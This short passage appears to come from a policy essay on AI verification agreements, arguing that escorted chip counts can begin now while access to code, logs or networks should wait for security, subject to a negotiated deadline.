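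Whether inspections should wait for better security depends on what inspectors would have access to. Escorted chip counts at known commercial sites can start now. Access to code, detailed logs or internal networks should wait until the owner can contain a hostile visitor or device. An owner could use unfinished security work as an excuse to postpone that access forever, so the agreement should set a deadline for the work and specify what the other side may withhold if the owner misses it.
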